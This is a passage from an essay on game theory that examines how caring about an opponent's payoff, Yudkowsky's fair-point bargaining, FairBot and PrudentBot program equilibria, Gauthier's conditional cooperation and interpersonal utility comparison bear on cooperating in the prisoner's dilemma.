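At a = b = 1, the equations have no solution for any outcome in the post's game, since they can both hold only if x₁ + x₂ = 0. The multiplier grows as the weights approach 1, from about 5 when both are 0.9 to about 50 when both are 0.99. Above 1, the formula gives answers again, but they are absurd. With both weights at 2, U₁ is −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so two people who care this much about each other would both be worse off whenever either received more.

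Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, interpret ab < 1 as requiring that people's feelings not reinforce each other without limit. If two people love each other or hate each other, their feelings can't be too strong. If one loves and the other hates, the condition always holds because ab is negative.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked more generally when a group of people who care about each other's utilities have well-defined preferences about who gets what. His answer uses *dominant-diagonal* matrices, which here means that we can rescale everybody's utility so that small changes in other people's utilities have a combined effect of less than one on each person's own. Heifetz and colleagues write that for two people this requires both weights to be below 1 in size. But their definition allows rescaling,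 so weights of 2 and ¼ should also pass. For two people who wish each other well, the condition is again that the product ab is less than 1.

They also prove that if people affect each other only through such feelings, and the feelings don't reinforce each other too much, then the outcome is Pareto optimal when everybody does what is best for herself, taking other people's welfare as given, so nobody faces a prisoner's dilemma. The theorem doesn't apply to the post's game, because Column's move changes Row's points directly as well as Row's feelings about Column.

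Solving the two equations together is harmless, then, but adding concern to a finished table isn't. Suppose both players have a λ of ½, and somebody has correctly written their utilities into the table for the post's game. Row sees that Column's numbers are utilities, remembers the commenter's advice, and adds half of each to its own:

| Outcome | Row's utility, Column's utility | Row's after adding half of Column's |
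|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4.5, 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Only Row cooperates | 2.5, 5 | 5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 4.5 |

Row now cooperates whatever Column does. Row cares about Column at a weight of ½ but acts as if the weight were 0.8, because it has counted Column's points twice and increased the weight on its own by only a quarter. By Row's own standards, this is a mistake. Hanson's rule prevents this kind of error, which the commenter's talk of "utility" makes more likely.

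### Sen's objections

The rule that a payoff table contains everything a player cares about depends on what "cares about" means. Economists have often defined preferences by choices. If someone chooses x when y was available, they say she prefers x, and her utility is just a set of numbers that ranks x above y. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked this approach, known as *revealed preference*. He observed that it makes anyone who chooses consistently a maximizer of her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

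On this definition, players in a true prisoner's dilemma are certain to defect. If somebody cooperates, the theorist concludes that she preferred to cooperate and that the table was wrong. Nobody can refute this claim, but a player can't use it to decide whether to cooperate, because the table depends on what she decides. Sen grants that the approach has some content, since people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent. But he thinks it leaves out other evidence about what people prefer, and that what it calls a preference may be a compromise between personal welfare and other considerations.

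Hanson's rule can guide a player only if the numbers describe what she cares about before she chooses. If they do, it makes sense to ask whether she should always act on them. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment is relevant to that question.

Sen uses *sympathy* for cases where another person's welfare directly affects one's own. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock 2019) quotes his example of feeling sick at the knowledge that others are being tortured. Sen calls action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the person shares in the pleasure she gives. *Commitment* is choosing an option that one believes will leave one with less welfare than another available option. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* quotes Sen's remark that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

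A payoff table can easily include sympathy. If Row enjoys Column's 5 points, Row's own entry goes up. Row is then no worse off for having helped, so the commenter's willingness "to do poorly" can only mean doing poorly in material payoffs.

A caring weight can also represent some kinds of commitment, because it need not stand for a feeling. Row can rank an outcome higher because Column gets more, and act on that ranking, without expecting any pleasure from it. The commenter's friend might be like this. Peacock argues that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects. Someone may know that helping will make her feel better, yet help for another reason. If so, taking pleasure in a friend's good luck is no evidence that a person is secretly selfish.

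But in a later article, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even if those goals are already unselfish, so commitment is more than another entry in the table. Living in a society gives a person reasons to consider other people's goals too. A player could write down everything she wants, see that defecting would get her more of it, and cooperate anyway because she accepts a rule that would be better for both players if both followed it.

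A defender of revealed preference would say that she must have wanted to follow the rule, and would change the table to reflect that. This seems a poor description of somebody who keeps a promise she wishes she hadn't made. If Sen is right, the payoff-table view is wrong to say that a rational player always acts on the numbers in the finished table. That doesn't help the anonymous commenter much, because a person can follow a rule without caring about the opponent. She could cooperate with the paperclip maximizer on principle and be indifferent to paperclips.

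### Deciding what an agent will care about

The commenter has a better reply if we read the claim as being about how to build or describe a friendly agent. Jamison (2011) remarks that game theorists tend to assume they have a full and correct description of the game. A designer choosing an agent's utility function doesn't have one yet, because the agent's utilities depend on that choice.

Suppose a designer is building two identical agents to play the post's game once, and the agents have no reason to cooperate apart from their utilities. With a λ of 0 they get 2 points each, and with a λ of 1 they get 3 each. Both pairs follow Hanson's rule, since every agent acts on its own utilities and adds nothing to them, so the designer can't use the rule to choose which pair to build.

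One could answer that the designer has a payoff table too. A designer who cares only about points should choose a λ of 1 here, since it produces more of them. The agents then care about each other for each other's sake, even though the designer gave them that concern only to get points. This works at least when both players are friendly, but the same agent would get nothing against a selfish opponent.

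The designer also has to decide whom the agent should be friendly to. Yudkowsky's example puts humanity and "Friendly AI" on the same side, against a paperclip maximizer. Such an AI is friendly because it shares humanity's concerns, and like humanity, it would prefer to save three billion people and leave the maximizer with no paperclips.

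## The view that an agent should cooperate only where it cannot be exploited

Humanity and the paperclip maximizer don't care about each other's payoffs, but each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each could be sure that the other would keep its side of a bargain, they could save two billion people and make two paperclips without changing what they value. In his post, Yudkowsky assumes that such agents can bind themselves to a deal and works out which deals they should accept.

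### The fair point

In the post's four-round game, Yudkowsky thinks Row should turn down an offer of 9 points for itself and 14 for Column, although each side gets only 8 if talks fail. He judges offers against a *fair point*, N, which he takes to be 12 points each in this game. An agent is *exploitable* if it accepts less than its share at N while its opponent gets more. Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the same rule applies to the disagreement outcome, so Row should accept less than 8 only if Column also gets less than 8. Row would therefore refuse to give in to blackmail, such as a threat by Column to do damage outside the game unless Row settled for 6 points and let Column have 16.

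The rule is most useful when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Column believes that the fair division is 11 for Row and 13 for itself, and resents an even split as much as Row resents the offer of 9. If both hold out for the division they think is fair, they get 8 each. Row can't accept 11 and 13, because Column would then gain a point from its idea of fairness, and other agents would have a reason to adopt similar ideas. But Row can accept a deal that gives it 10 and Column 11. Column would have had 12 by agreeing with Row, so it gains nothing by disagreeing. Column can accept the deal for the same reason, since Row gets less than the 11 that Column thought Row deserved.

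| Deal (Row, Column) | Row, whose fair point is (12, 12) | Column, whose fair point is (11, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | Accepts | Refuses, because Row gets more than 11 |
| 11, 13 | Refuses, because Column gets more than 12 | Accepts |
| 9, 14 | Refuses, because Column gets more than 12 | Accepts |
| 11, 12 | Refuses, because Column doesn't get less than 12 | Refuses, because Row doesn't get less than 11 |
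| 10, 11 | Accepts | Accepts |

The 13 is slightly too high for this game. The players' points add up to 24 only when both cooperate throughout, so if Row gets 11, Column can get at most 12⅔, even if they choose between deals by drawing lots. Row's reason for refusing is the same with either number.

### How much a disagreement should cost

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent draw up a list of deals, starting with its own fair point, with each deal worse for both sides than the one before. His example for Row begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Each step lowers Row's payoff by 2 points and Column's by 1. The list should perhaps stop well above the disagreement outcome, which remains as a last resort.

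Suppose Column thinks that (97, 103) is fair and makes its list in the same way, so that Column loses 2 points at each step and Row loses 1. Its list runs (97, 103), (96, 101), (95, 99), (94, 97). Row's fourth deal is also (94, 97), so they settle there. Column gets 3 points less than it would have from an even split, so it has no reason to exaggerate. But if Column was sincere, the two players have wasted 9 of the 200 points over an honest difference of 3.

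Whether Column has really lost depends on its other opportunities. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy only half the paperclips it wanted, at an unfairly low price. The limit is no penalty if the agent can get the same offer next door and buy all its paperclips for less.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method, in which each agent gets what its opponent thinks is that agent's fair share. Row would get 97 and Column 100, which is better for both than 94 and 97. In the four-round game they would get 11 and 12. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because an agent's idea of fairness affects only what its opponent gets.

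Another commenter objected that this leaves Column with no reason to treat Row decently. The commenter imagined "pirates", who put their own payoff first but break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other side. A pirate could declare that Row deserves almost nothing and still collect its 100 points. "Petty sadists", who would give up a little to make somebody else worse off, would do the same. Yudkowsky's lists discourage both because Column loses something by exaggerating.

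The caring weight λ shows how large this deterrent is. Suppose each agent's list takes *s* points from the other side for every point the agent gives up. In Yudkowsky's example *s* is ½, and in Armstrong's method it is effectively zero. When Column exaggerates, it loses *s* points for every point Row loses, so exaggerating appeals to Column only if its λ is below −*s*. Half-point deductions therefore deter all but very spiteful opponents. Armstrong's method fails against the slightest spite, but it works well if Column has any goodwill, since Column can then leave Row its full 100 points without losing any itself. With a very small amount of caring, the two sides could avoid the points lost by punishing each other.

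Yudkowsky's reply to Armstrong was about populations. Suppose some agents are pushovers who will accept (97, 103) as soon as Column claims that it is fair. The claim gains Column 3 points from each pushover. With half-point deductions, it loses Column 3 points with each of the other agents, so Column comes out ahead only if pushovers are in the majority. With deductions of a tenth of a point, the loss would be only a third of a point, and Column would come out ahead once pushovers made up more than a tenth of the population. In general, Column comes out ahead when the pushovers' share is above the deduction, *s*. With no deductions, a single pushover is enough to tempt everyone to exaggerate, and the exaggerators then have to deal with each other. Under Armstrong's method, two agents who each claim 140 of the 200 points end up with 60 each.

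The commenter who came up with the pirates called punishment for unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation, and expected that intelligent agents would need it less and less if they could read each other's decision procedures perfectly. That seems right if the agents can also be sure there are no pushovers.

### Accepting an unfair deal some of the time

A different way to discourage unfair demands is to accept them at random. If Column insists on 11 for Row and 13 for itself, one commenter would have Row accept with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise let the talks fail. Column then gets an average of

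0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12,

exactly what it would have got by agreeing to Row's fair point. Row averages 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4.

Row can find the right probability of accepting by dividing Column's gain at Row's fair point by Column's gain from its demand, measuring both gains from the disagreement outcome. Here the probability is 4/5. For the offer of 9 and 14 it is 4/6, so Row could accept two-thirds of the time and average 8⅔ points. This is better for Row than always refusing, and Column still averages only 12. If Row wants Column to lose by exaggerating, it can accept slightly less often.

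The commenter guessed that if both sides used this method, they would average about 11 and 12, the same as under Armstrong's method. They could reach these averages by choosing Column's deal half the time, Row's deal three-eighths of the time and no deal one-eighth of the time. To avoid even this waste, the commenter suggested adding a third party, Charlie, who receives whatever Alice and Bob's disagreement leaves over. Charlie would then profit from disagreements and might bribe Alice or Bob to start one. The commenter admitted that the idea fails if everyone must be part of the same deal.

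Under all these rules, when the lot falls on refusal, Row would still rather give in and get 11 points than refuse and get 8. If Column expects Row to give in, the threat to refuse has no effect. A selfish agent therefore needs a way to commit itself beforehand, which the agents in the post have because they can read each other's source code.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

The simplest program that can use its opponent's code, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if that code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It never cooperates while its opponent defects, but it also defects against a copy of itself with a trivial difference in wording. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve the problem, because if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

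The first solution, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

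Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so when two of them meet, mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate. Under this theorem, if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself.

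1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate. It would contain a proof that each one cooperates, so each would find the proof it was looking for and would cooperate.
2. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning. It therefore proves that *if* "both cooperate" is provable, both cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is then provable outright. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

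This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. It also works for a FairBot that gives up after checking all proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and gets 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

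CooperateBot fails the second test because it would cooperate with DefectBot too, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. DefectBot fails the first test. FairBot and a second PrudentBot pass both, and PrudentBot cooperates with them by the same kind of reasoning as before. The second test needs slightly stronger axioms, without which PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with its own copy. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but if Peano arithmetic were contradictory, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is free of contradictions, so PrudentBot adds this as an axiom for the second test.

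PrudentBot's decision has to depend on how its opponent acts toward a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this type bases its decision only on how its opponent acts toward it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents cooperate with the program, so it cannot distinguish between them.

No program gets more than 3 points against FairBot, and FairBot itself gets 3. If both players choose FairBot, neither can do better by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, emphasises that the players don't need to coordinate on a program in advance. But no program is best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate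 with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 points against it and PrudentBot gets 2.

These results show that cooperation without goodwill is possible in a single round, but under conditions that real agents rarely meet. Barasz and colleagues admit that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, that people's ability to read each other only faintly resembles it, and that the searches might take impossibly long. They also leave the bargaining problem open. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, programs modelled on FairBot still have to agree on one, so they also need something like Yudkowsky's fair point.

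### Is it wrong to defect against CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with an example about the common cold. You have a cold and would prefer to stay home so your friends don't catch it. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. You could say the virus is cooperating with you, and you could cooperate in return by going out and infecting people, but hardly anyone would feel obliged to.

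The virus example is a good argument against owing cooperation to everything that happens to benefit us, but a weak one against the anonymous commenter, because most people give a virus's interests no weight. Barasz and colleagues concede in a footnote that if you cared about viruses about as much as you care about your friends' health, you would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. When the unconditional cooperator is a trusting person, a friend who values that person's payoff as much as their own (λ = 1) has no reason to regret cooperating.

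### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Thirty years before FairBot, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) that an egoist has good reason to become something like it. Gauthier's egoists include anyone whose interests have no necessary connection with those of the people she deals with, so the island doctor who cares only about her own patients qualifies, even though she isn't selfish in the everyday sense.

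*Morals by Agreement*, the book Gauthier was then finishing, starts from people like this. He calls them "non-tuist", from the Latin for "you", because they take no interest in the interests of those they bargain with. Margaret Moore explains that this assumption is attractive because nobody doubts that self-interest can move people to act. If moral rules serve each person's interests, the reason to follow them is easy to explain. An argument that began with people who already cared about each other would give those who didn't no reason to follow the rules.

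Gauthier had once thought that no such argument could work, and wrote in 1967 that considerations of advantage could hardly justify accepting a real disadvantage. He changed his mind after considering how an egoist's way of choosing affects the situations she gets into. An egoist gets the most she can out of every situation, but other people can tell she is an egoist and won't cooperate with her. A *conditional cooperator*, whom Gauthier later called a constrained maximizer, cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. When two conditional cooperators meet and recognise each other, each gets 3 points, where two egoists would each get 2. When a conditional cooperator recognises an egoist, she defects and does no worse than an egoist would.

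Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on reputation, since he applies it to a person who knows that she will face such a choice only once in her life. His cooperator would therefore keep cooperating with another of her kind in the last round of a long series, when an egoist would stop. Cooperation in the last round is good evidence that an agent isn't merely prudent, but it doesn't prove that the agent cares about the other's payoff.

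The argument depends on how well people can recognise each other, as Gauthier says, and on how many cooperators there are. Suppose, using the post's payoffs, that half the population are conditional cooperators. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *r*, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets an egoist, she mistakes the egoist for a cooperator with probability *m* and gets the sucker outcome. Conditional cooperators then do better than egoists only if *r* is more than five times *m*. If they are only a tenth of the population, *r* must be more than 21 times *m*. These conditions are demanding for strangers but may be easy enough to meet for people who know each other well.

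An egoist might prefer to *pretend* to be a conditional cooperator. Gauthier accepts that this is sometimes the best policy, but says nobody has shown that it always is, because others may be too good at detecting pretence or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. He also considers the objection that a person who becomes a cooperator for selfish reasons is still an egoist. He answers that her reasons for choosing the disposition don't matter, and calls the choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

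Gauthier's constraint limits what a person chooses without changing how she evaluates outcomes, so she still prefers 5 points to 3 but doesn't take the 5. A friend with a λ of 1, by contrast, prefers mutual cooperation in the first place and needs no constraint.

Gauthier's conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, including someone who would cooperate whatever she did. She could defect against that person and get 5 points without losing the cooperation of people like herself, provided their cooperation depends only on how she treats other conditional cooperators. Her self-interested reason for giving up egoism therefore seems to favor PrudentBot's disposition over the one Gauthier gave her.

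### Selfish reasons to weight the other's payoff

A selfish agent may even find it useful to give weight to its opponent's payoff. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, distinguish an agent that wants its opponent to do well from a self-interested one. They think the caring agent should clearly be willing to sacrifice some of its own payoff, as the anonymous commenter did. They think the self-interested agent should do so only when it expects the other agent to reciprocate and leave both better off.

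Their two agents play a long series of games, each one new. In most of the experiments, each player has 16 possible moves and the computer draws every payoff at random between 0 and 1. No move is labelled "cooperate", so Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, doesn't help. Instead, each agent adopts an *attitude* between −1 and 1, which works like the caring weight λ. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of the altered game and play it, but they receive the payoffs of the original game.

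An agent's average score over 1,000 such games depended mostly on its opponent's attitude, but the agent also did slightly better with a small positive attitude whenever its opponent's was zero or above. Both agents gained when both attitudes were positive. Announcing an attitude isn't enough, because an indifferent agent gains by claiming to be friendly, and an opponent that believes the claim loses.

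The agents therefore have to judge each other by their moves. In Damer and Gini's *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, an agent keeps 400 guesses about its opponent's attitude, what the opponent believes the agent's attitude to be, and how the opponent chooses between equilibria. It gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the opponent's moves well. It then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the opponent's, but keeps it between 0 and 1. An agent with an attitude below 0 would give up some of its own payoff to take revenge, and two agents with attitudes above 1 would be in conflict because each would want the other to have the larger payoff.

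If two such agents began with zero concern for each other and estimated each other perfectly, they could reach full concern in about ten steps. Against an opponent that stays at zero, the agent stays at 0.1 and gives up a point only when the opponent gains more than ten. This limits its losses while showing that it is willing to cooperate. In the experiments, agents learned enough to cooperate within a small number of games, and they did well even when the opponent's attitude drifted. They learned nothing useful when the opponent had more than a 5% chance of changing completely after each game.

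At an attitude of 1, this agent gives its opponent's payoff the same weight as its own, so it makes the same choices as a friend who cares equally about both sides. But it isn't friendly, because it adopted the attitude to get a better response from its opponent and will lower the attitude if the response gets worse.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) gives a selfish reason for an agent to give weight to other agents' values, even if it never meets them. The argument builds on what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*, the reasoning by which humanity might cooperate with a paperclip maximizer that was likely to make the same decision. Suppose Row thinks Column will make the same choice it does with probability *p*. In the post's game, cooperating is then worth 3*p* points on average and defecting is worth 2*p*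 + 5(1 − *p*), so Row should cooperate if *p* is at least 5/6. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because Row's choice doesn't *cause* Column's.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe so large that it probably contains many distant civilisations, some of whose members reason as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to do the same for ours. Oesterheld argues that to get all the available gains from this kind of trade, participants should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* calls this sum a compromise utility function and treats it as an ideal that participants would have to approximate with simpler rules.

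The two island doctors, for example, would each cure more of their own patients if both maximised the total number of cures. Each would then act as if she cared equally about all the patients, even if she cared only about her own. But she has this reason only for what her collaborators care about. A being that can't reason in a similar way, such as an infant, therefore counts only if some participant cares about it. A friend, by contrast, could care about the infant directly.

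### The same game with different motives and policies

An agent's motive is what it values, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose. FairBot and PrudentBot have no utility function, so their rows show the motive of a selfish designer who might use them. Each pair of numbers shows the points from a single round of the post's game, with the agent's first and its opponent's second.

| Agent | Motive | Policy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a copy |
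|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | λ = 1 | Maximise the total | Cooperates: 3, 3 | Cooperates: 0, 5 | Cooperates: 3, 3 |
| FairBot | λ = 0 | Cooperate if the opponent provably will | Cooperates: 3, 3 | Defects: 2, 2 | Cooperates: 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | λ = 0 | As FairBot, but only if the opponent also provably defects against DefectBot | Defects: 5, 0 | Defects: 2, 2 | Cooperates: 3, 3 |
| Plain selfish agent | λ = 0 | Defect, because defection dominates | Defects: 5, 0 | Defects: 2, 2 | Defects: 2, 2 |

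If each agent met each of these opponents once, PrudentBot would score 10 points in total, a plain selfish agent 9, FairBot 8 and a friend 6. The friend's opponents would score 11 points between them, more than any other agent's opponents. FairBot treats the unconditional cooperator exactly as the friend does, so kindness to a trusting opponent doesn't prove that an agent cares about that opponent. A designer with a λ of 1 could also choose FairBot, since its policy doesn't refer to the designer's values.

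## How much one agent's utility should count for another

A friend with a caring weight (λ) of 1 counts its opponent's payoff as much as its own. This is easy to apply when both payoffs are measured in the same unit, such as dollars or patients cured. But the anonymous commenter wrote about *utility*, and we can't tell from two agents' choices how many units of one agent's utility equal one unit of the other's.

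### Why utilities have no common unit

Decision theorists usually construct a utility function from the gambles an agent would accept. In the post's game, Column's utilities are 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The 3 means that Column is indifferent between mutual cooperation for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of its best outcome and a 40% chance of its worst. The 2 means that Column is indifferent between mutual defection for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of its best outcome and a 60% chance of its worst.

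The utilities represent only these odds. *Comparing Utilities* (Demski, 2020) explains that we can give the best and worst outcomes any values we like, as long as the best gets the higher one. If we give Column's worst outcome 100 and its best 150, mutual cooperation gets 130, and Column makes the same choices as before. In general, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves its preferences unchanged.

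Adding a constant to Column's numbers makes no difference to a friend either, because it adds the same amount to every outcome Row is comparing. Multiplying them does make a difference. Here is the post's game with Column's numbers multiplied by ten:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 20 |

Column still defects whatever Row does. Row still gives up 2 by cooperating, but Column now gains 30 from it instead of 3, so the λ Row needs to cooperate falls from 2/3 to 1/15. A Row with a λ of 0.1 would defect in the original game and cooperate in this one, even though Column's preferences and behavior are the same in both. If we divided Column's payoffs by ten instead, Row would need a λ of 6⅔, so it would defect even if it valued Column's payoff as much as its own.

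A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* asked how anyone could count another agent's utility except in that agent's own terms. The commenter thought people are similar enough in practice to estimate each other's utility as "my utility if I were in your shoes". They can also use dollars as a substitute, though a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he had simply assumed a fair division. He hoped that working out how agents should use one would help show what it should be.

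Bargainers don't always need a common unit to choose a deal. Another commenter suggested choosing the deal with the largest *product* of the two sides' gains over the Nash equilibrium, a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. In the four-round game, the even deal gives each side 4 points more than no deal, for a product of 16, while the deal that gives Row 9 and Column 14 has a product of only 6. If we multiply Column's payoffs by ten, the products become 160 and 60, so the even deal still has the larger product.

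But this rule is a poor guide to how much a friend should care. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 100 units and each gets nothing if talks fail. The rule gives them 50 each. If Column could also destroy 40 of Row's existing units when talks fail, the rule would give Row 30 and Column 70, even though Column's power to do more damage doesn't make its interests more important.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi accepted that the old idea of welfare as a sum of utilities that people can measure and compare by intuition hadn't survived criticism. But suppose someone choosing on behalf of Row and Column treats gambles consistently and always favors a change that helps one of them without hurting the other. Harsanyi's theorem implies that this person must act as if maximizing Row's utility plus some positive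 multiple of Column's. The theorem doesn't determine the multiple, which could be tiny, so a friend still has to decide how much the other's utility counts.

Many economists have concluded that nobody can sensibly compare the utilities of different people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) agrees with Harsanyi that if this were true, there would be little left to discuss in rational ethics. The anonymous commenter's advice would also have no definite meaning.

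### Three ways to set the scale

Suppose Row wants to choose a film to watch with Column and give equal weight to what each of them wants. Row rates four films from 0 to 10, and Column rates them from 0 to 100. If Row adds the ratings, the western beats the comedy 101 to 30. If Column had used a scale from 0 to 1, the comedy would have won 10.2 to 2. Row could avoid this dependence on scale by stretching both sets of ratings to the same range, or by dividing each set by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, so that both sets have the same variance.

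| Film | Row's rating | Column's rating | Total with equal ranges (0 to 10) | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1 | 100 | 11 | 2.81 |
| Comedy | 10 | 20 | 12 | 2.62 |
| Musical | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.10 |
| Documentary | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.52 |

Row should choose the comedy if we scale both agents' ratings to equal ranges, but the western if we scale them to equal variances. Column has one clear favorite and rates the other films low, so Column's ratings vary less than Row's, and dividing by the standard deviation gives Column's preference for the western more weight.

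Scaling both agents' utilities to equal ranges gives too much weight to the extremes. Suppose the cinema is also showing a horror film, which Column rates 0 and Row rates −10. This doubles Row's range, so the differences between Row's other ratings count for half as much. The western then beats the comedy by 15.5 to 12, even though neither Row nor Column would choose the horror film.

Whether the variances are equal depends on how likely each option is, and the table treats all four films as equally likely. If the cinema adds a second western that Row and Column both rate the same as the first, and all five films are equally likely, the comedy wins by 2.64 to 2.54. The western, Column's favorite, loses because a copy of it was added. Row could prevent this by giving each western half the usual probability, but someone then has to decide which options count as the same.

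Neither method accounts for the choice mattering more to one person than to the other. Both give the same answer whether Column hardly cares about films or has looked forward to this western for months. This does little harm when the choice is between films, but it gives absurd results in Yudkowsky's dilemma between human lives and paperclips. Humanity's best and worst outcomes there are three billion lives apart, and the paperclip maximizer's are three paperclips apart. Both methods therefore make one paperclip worth a billion lives, so a friend with a λ of 1 would give up a billion lives to make two paperclips.

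Harsanyi's own method for comparing utilities does allow for different stakes. It asks a person to imagine changing places with somebody else, taking on that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Row would compare the loss from being Row at the western instead of the comedy with the loss from being Column at the comedy instead of the western. If Row's loss would be greater, Row should choose the comedy. Row should choose the western only if the gap between Column's best and worst films is worth more than 11.25 points on Row's scale. Adler explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that such preferences rank pairings of outcomes and individuals instead of outcomes alone.

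It is hard to know what Row should imagine. If Row imagines sitting through the comedy with Row's own love of comedies, it learns nothing about Column. If Row takes on Column's tastes completely, it learns how Column ranks the films and which gambles Column would accept, but those facts already failed to provide a common scale. Adler considers Harsanyi's reliance on empathy problematic. Gandjour argues that neither Harsanyi's model nor its recent successors can compare how strongly different people prefer things. Fontaine (2010) reports in *The homeless observer* that Harsanyi's attention moved from empathetic understanding towards what agents don't know about each other between the 1950s and the mid-1960s.

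Changing places is still the best of these methods for people who know each other, because Row can use evidence that isn't in the ratings. For example, Column may have talked about the western for weeks, or may usually forget a film by the next morning. This evidence helps only if similar behavior reflects similar feelings in both of them, which is a reasonable assumption about two people but a poor one about a person and a paperclip maximizer.

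### Exaggerated preferences and utility monsters

If Row gives weight to how strongly Column claims to want something, Column has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Row has a λ of ½ and would otherwise defect in the post's game. Column announces that its utilities are twice as large as Row thought. If Row believes this, the λ it needs in order to cooperate falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so Row cooperates and Column gains 3 points. Row can't detect the lie by watching what Column does, because an agent whose utilities really were twice as large would make the same choices.

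A lower λ doesn't solve the problem, because Column can exaggerate more. Even if Row's λ were only 0.01, Column could get Row to cooperate by multiplying its reported payoffs by 67. Only an agent with a λ of zero is safe from this.

Equal ranges prevent Column from multiplying all its numbers, but Column can still misreport the numbers in between. Column really rates the comedy at 20, and the comedy wins 12 to 11. If Column claims to rate it at 0, the western wins 11 to 10. Demski thinks the best strategy under equal ranges is to choose a threshold and claim to love everything above it and hate everything below it. If people couldn't lie about their preferences, they would have an incentive to actually make them that extreme. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be examples of this.

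Equal variances make exaggeration less attractive, because extreme ratings increase a person's variance and so reduce the weight of everything else they want. Demski reports that this method gives people no reason to misreport their preferences if everybody agrees on how likely each outcome is. But Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting methods, told him that this is far from true in real elections and that the method encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting.

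The most famous example of overwhelming preferences is Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more utility from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If we want the largest total utility, we should apparently give it everything. Derek Parfit replied that such a creature would have to be millions of times happier than anyone we know, and that we can't really imagine its life. His reply weakens the example as an objection to maximising happiness, but it doesn't help a cooperative agent that relies on what others report, because a liar can claim enormous utilities without being happy.

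Demski points out that if utilities only record preferences, we can't suppose that one creature's utilities are much larger than another's until we have a scale for comparing them. If a creature looks like a utility monster on one scale, that may be a reason to choose a different scale.

A selfish person can also gain extra weight without lying. Suppose Row has a λ of ½, Column has a λ of zero, and a mediator wants to maximise the sum of their utilities. Row's utility is its own payoff plus half of Column's, while Column's utility is its own payoff. The sum therefore counts each of Column's points 1½ times and each of Row's once. If Column's λ were also ½, their points would count equally.

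This is arguably correct, since the mediator is only giving Row what it wants. But it means a person who becomes more generous gets less help from others. The mediator can avoid this by adding up only material payoffs, provided those payoffs have a common unit.

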